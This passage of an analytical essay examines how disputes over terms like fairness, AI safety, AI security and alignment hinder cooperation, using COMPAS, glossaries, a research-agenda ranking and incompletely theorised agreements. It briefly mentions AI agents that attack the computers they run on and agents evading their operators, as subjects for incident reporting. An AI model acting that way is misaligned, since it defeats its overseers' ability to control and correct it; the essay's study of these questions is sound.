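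The quarrel was about COMPAS, a program that estimates an arrested person's risk of being arrested again. Courts can use its scores when deciding whether to release someone before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. Among people who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. ProPublica called this unfair. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the program was fair because people with the same score had the same risk of rearrest, whatever their race.

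Both could be right about the numbers. For example, the police might later arrest 500 of the 1,000 people in one group and 300 of the 1,000 in another. In each group, a program labels 60 per cent of the people later arrested high-risk, and 60 per cent of its high-risk labels are correct. In the first group it labels 500 people high-risk, including 200 of the 500 whom the police do not arrest (40 per cent). In the second it labels 300, including 120 of the 700 whom the police do not arrest (17 per cent). A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but someone the police do not arrest is more than twice as likely to receive one in the first group.

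Academics later showed that no imperfect program can avoid this conflict when arrest rates differ, just as the warehouse company's hiring tool could not satisfy every measure of fairness. The dispute over COMPAS did some good by drawing attention to a limit that anyone designing such a program has to face.

Even the word "algorithm" caused confusion, because computer scientists usually mean a precisely defined procedure that turns inputs into outputs, while the communications scholar Christian Sandvig means the overall process, including people's decisions about what the computer should do. A fair procedure can be part of an unfair process. Mulligan and colleagues cite fieldwork by Angèle Christin, who found that probation officers sometimes changed the information they entered until a risk program produced the score they thought the defendant deserved. An audit of the program alone would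 not reveal whether decisions in such a court were fair.

Mulligan and colleagues offer the Fairness Analytic, a list of about 20 questions to ask before arguing whether a system is fair. The questions include what fairness is for, whose point of view counts, who is supposed to behave fairly, and how much of the surrounding organisation belongs to the system. For COMPAS, they suggest that both sides could agree on the purpose of treating each person with dignity. The two sides disagreed on what the program should equalise. Northpointe chose the meaning of a score and ProPublica chose the rate of mistakes, while a defendant might care most about a fair hearing in their own case.

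Asking about the purpose can also reveal options that a debate over definitions would miss. Courts hold people before trial partly to make sure they turn up, and Mulligan and colleagues point out that courts could instead send people reminders of their court dates. A court could do this without first settling which statistical definition of fairness is right.

They saw confusion but did not measure it, and they applied their questions to COMPAS only after the main arguments had become clear. One of them hoped to use the list in pilot projects in 16 California counties, which would be a harder test. The COMPAS dispute shows that people can argue for a long time without realising that they want different things. It is weaker evidence that a shared definition would have ended the argument, because ProPublica and Northpointe would each have wanted their own definition adopted.

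### Definitions, glossaries and a taxonomy

A definition is most useful when it helps someone choose the right tool. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose using "AI safety" for preventing unintended harm and "AI security" for resisting deliberate attacks. They worry that using the terms vaguely dilutes research and misdirects policy. Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short code calculated from the message, so that the recipient notices if noise has changed a letter. But an attacker can change the message and calculate a new checksum. Detecting that takes a code that only someone with a secret key can produce, so an engineer who confused the two problems would choose the wrong protection.

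The distinction is less clear for an AI agent that attacks the computers it runs on. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety. *AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 agenda that calls for a standard taxonomy, includes containing potentially malicious AI agents in its definition of AI security. Two works that set out to clarify the same term therefore define its scope differently.

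Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, take a more modest approach, with a glossary of eight terms that records disagreement as well as meaning. Its entry for "existential risk", for example, shows that safety researchers use the phrase for human extinction, while ethics researchers may also use it for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Someone who knows this can ask a speaker which they mean.

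Some of the other entries are less helpful. The glossary defines alignment as the degree to which an AI does what we want, and the control problem as the difficulty of getting it to do what we want. Those definitions reduce the control problem to the difficulty of alignment, although people could control a machine without aligning it. The glossary also omits specification, robustness, assurance and trust.

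Bristow and colleagues are most convincing on what words imply. Reserving "safety" for human extinction suggests that biased policing does not threaten the safety of the people police stop. Calling a discriminatory credit decision "misalignment" makes it sound like a matter of technical adjustment. They also borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, which people can share in outline, and a conception, one detailed interpretation of it. Someone could then reject one conception of AI safety, such as a view about the place of superintelligence in human history, without rejecting the whole subject.

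According to Bristow and colleagues, safety and ethics researchers disagree about how likely an uncontrollable AI is and about how to weigh future generations against people who suffer harm now. They do not claim that language is the root of the dispute. Two people could use "existential risk" in the same sense and still give it probabilities of 1 and 50 per cent. For such disagreements, Bristow and colleagues recommend that opponents agree on experiments that might change their minds.

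The call for a standard taxonomy in *AI Security Priorities* goes further than a glossary. It came out of an exercise in which experts rated 68 possible projects. Fourteen people, half of them from industry and the rest from government and civil society, attended the workshop where participants scored each project's importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort it would take, and two researchers counted existing projects with the same aim. The formula for cost-effectiveness was

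average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1)).

The taxonomy ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness, largely because the experts thought it would be cheap and few people were already working on it. It did not make the top ten for importance.

The ranking is also fragile. Participants scored importance from 1 to 5, and the organisers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. The taxonomy's average was 15.2. The only set of scores that fits this average and the published spread is one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. Had that 5 been a 4, the average would have dropped to 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness score from 0.51 to about 0.21. All the participants worked in cybersecurity, AI policy or national security, so the exercise can't show whether designers or ethicists would want a common taxonomy.

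The agenda's advice on how to do this is sensible. It suggests surveys of how people use key terms, tests of whether new definitions improve understanding, and a living glossary that explains where several definitions coexist. It also warns that standardising too early could suppress valuable differences, and that some disputes over words are actually about ideas. A taxonomy that followed this advice might closely resemble a longer version of the glossary by Bristow and colleagues.

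Any such document would still need people to use it. Norman could not get designers to adopt his preferred meaning of "affordance", and the makers of the bias benchmark could not get Google DeepMind to follow theirs. A reporting rule may be easier to enforce, because an editor can check whether a paper follows it. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to be published with a measure of how strongly it correlates with capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about what AI can do, proposes a standard for reporting which version of a model researchers tested and how they drew out its abilities. Readers can use this information without agreeing on what "safe" or "capable" means.

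### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

Some cooperation would be harder if everyone had to agree on definitions first. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made this argument for AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do but keep their different reasons for it. They thought researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with more distant ones could work together this way on selected policies.

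A law that requires companies to report serious AI failures could attract such support. A safety researcher might want early signs that agents are evading their operators, and an ethics researcher might want a record of people who have wrongly lost benefits. If they first had to agree on whether both problems are failures of "alignment", they might never draft the law.

Bristow and colleagues list open letters that brought together people with different concerns. In one, the signatories asked the EU to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act, and in another they sought legal protection for independent evaluators. These letters show that people can cooperate across the divide, but not that vague language helped them do it. The signatories may have understood one another and simply wanted the same law.

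Leaving a term open also causes difficulties when somebody has to apply it. If negotiators did not settle in the reporting law whether 50 people losing their benefits for a week is a serious failure, they would leave that decision to a regulator, a court or the company filing the report. The EU's lawmakers did something similar when they asked for an "appropriate" level of robustness, and providers are still waiting to learn what that means. Vagueness at this stage tends to favour whoever gets to interpret the term, which is often the company with the most money to spend on the question.

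The common rules for describing specimens at the museum Star and Griesemer studied suggest a way to combine openness with precision. AI developers could follow common rules for reporting which attacks they tried, how often the attacks succeeded and on which groups of users, even if their readers disagree about which results count as "robust". This works only if readers know that they disagree. If a safety researcher and an ethicist both sign a statement in favour of "human control" without knowing that they mean different things by it, they have not reached even an incompletely theorised agreement.

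Researchers could test how much a glossary helps by asking mixed teams to plan an audit of the same hiring tool. Some teams would get a glossary, some the questions from the Fairness Analytic, and some nothing. Each member would then write down separately what the team had agreed to measure. If the accounts matched more often in the teams with a glossary, there would be good reason to write more glossaries. Researchers would also need to check whether the teams had chosen something worth measuring, since people can understand one another and still leave out what matters most to the applicants.
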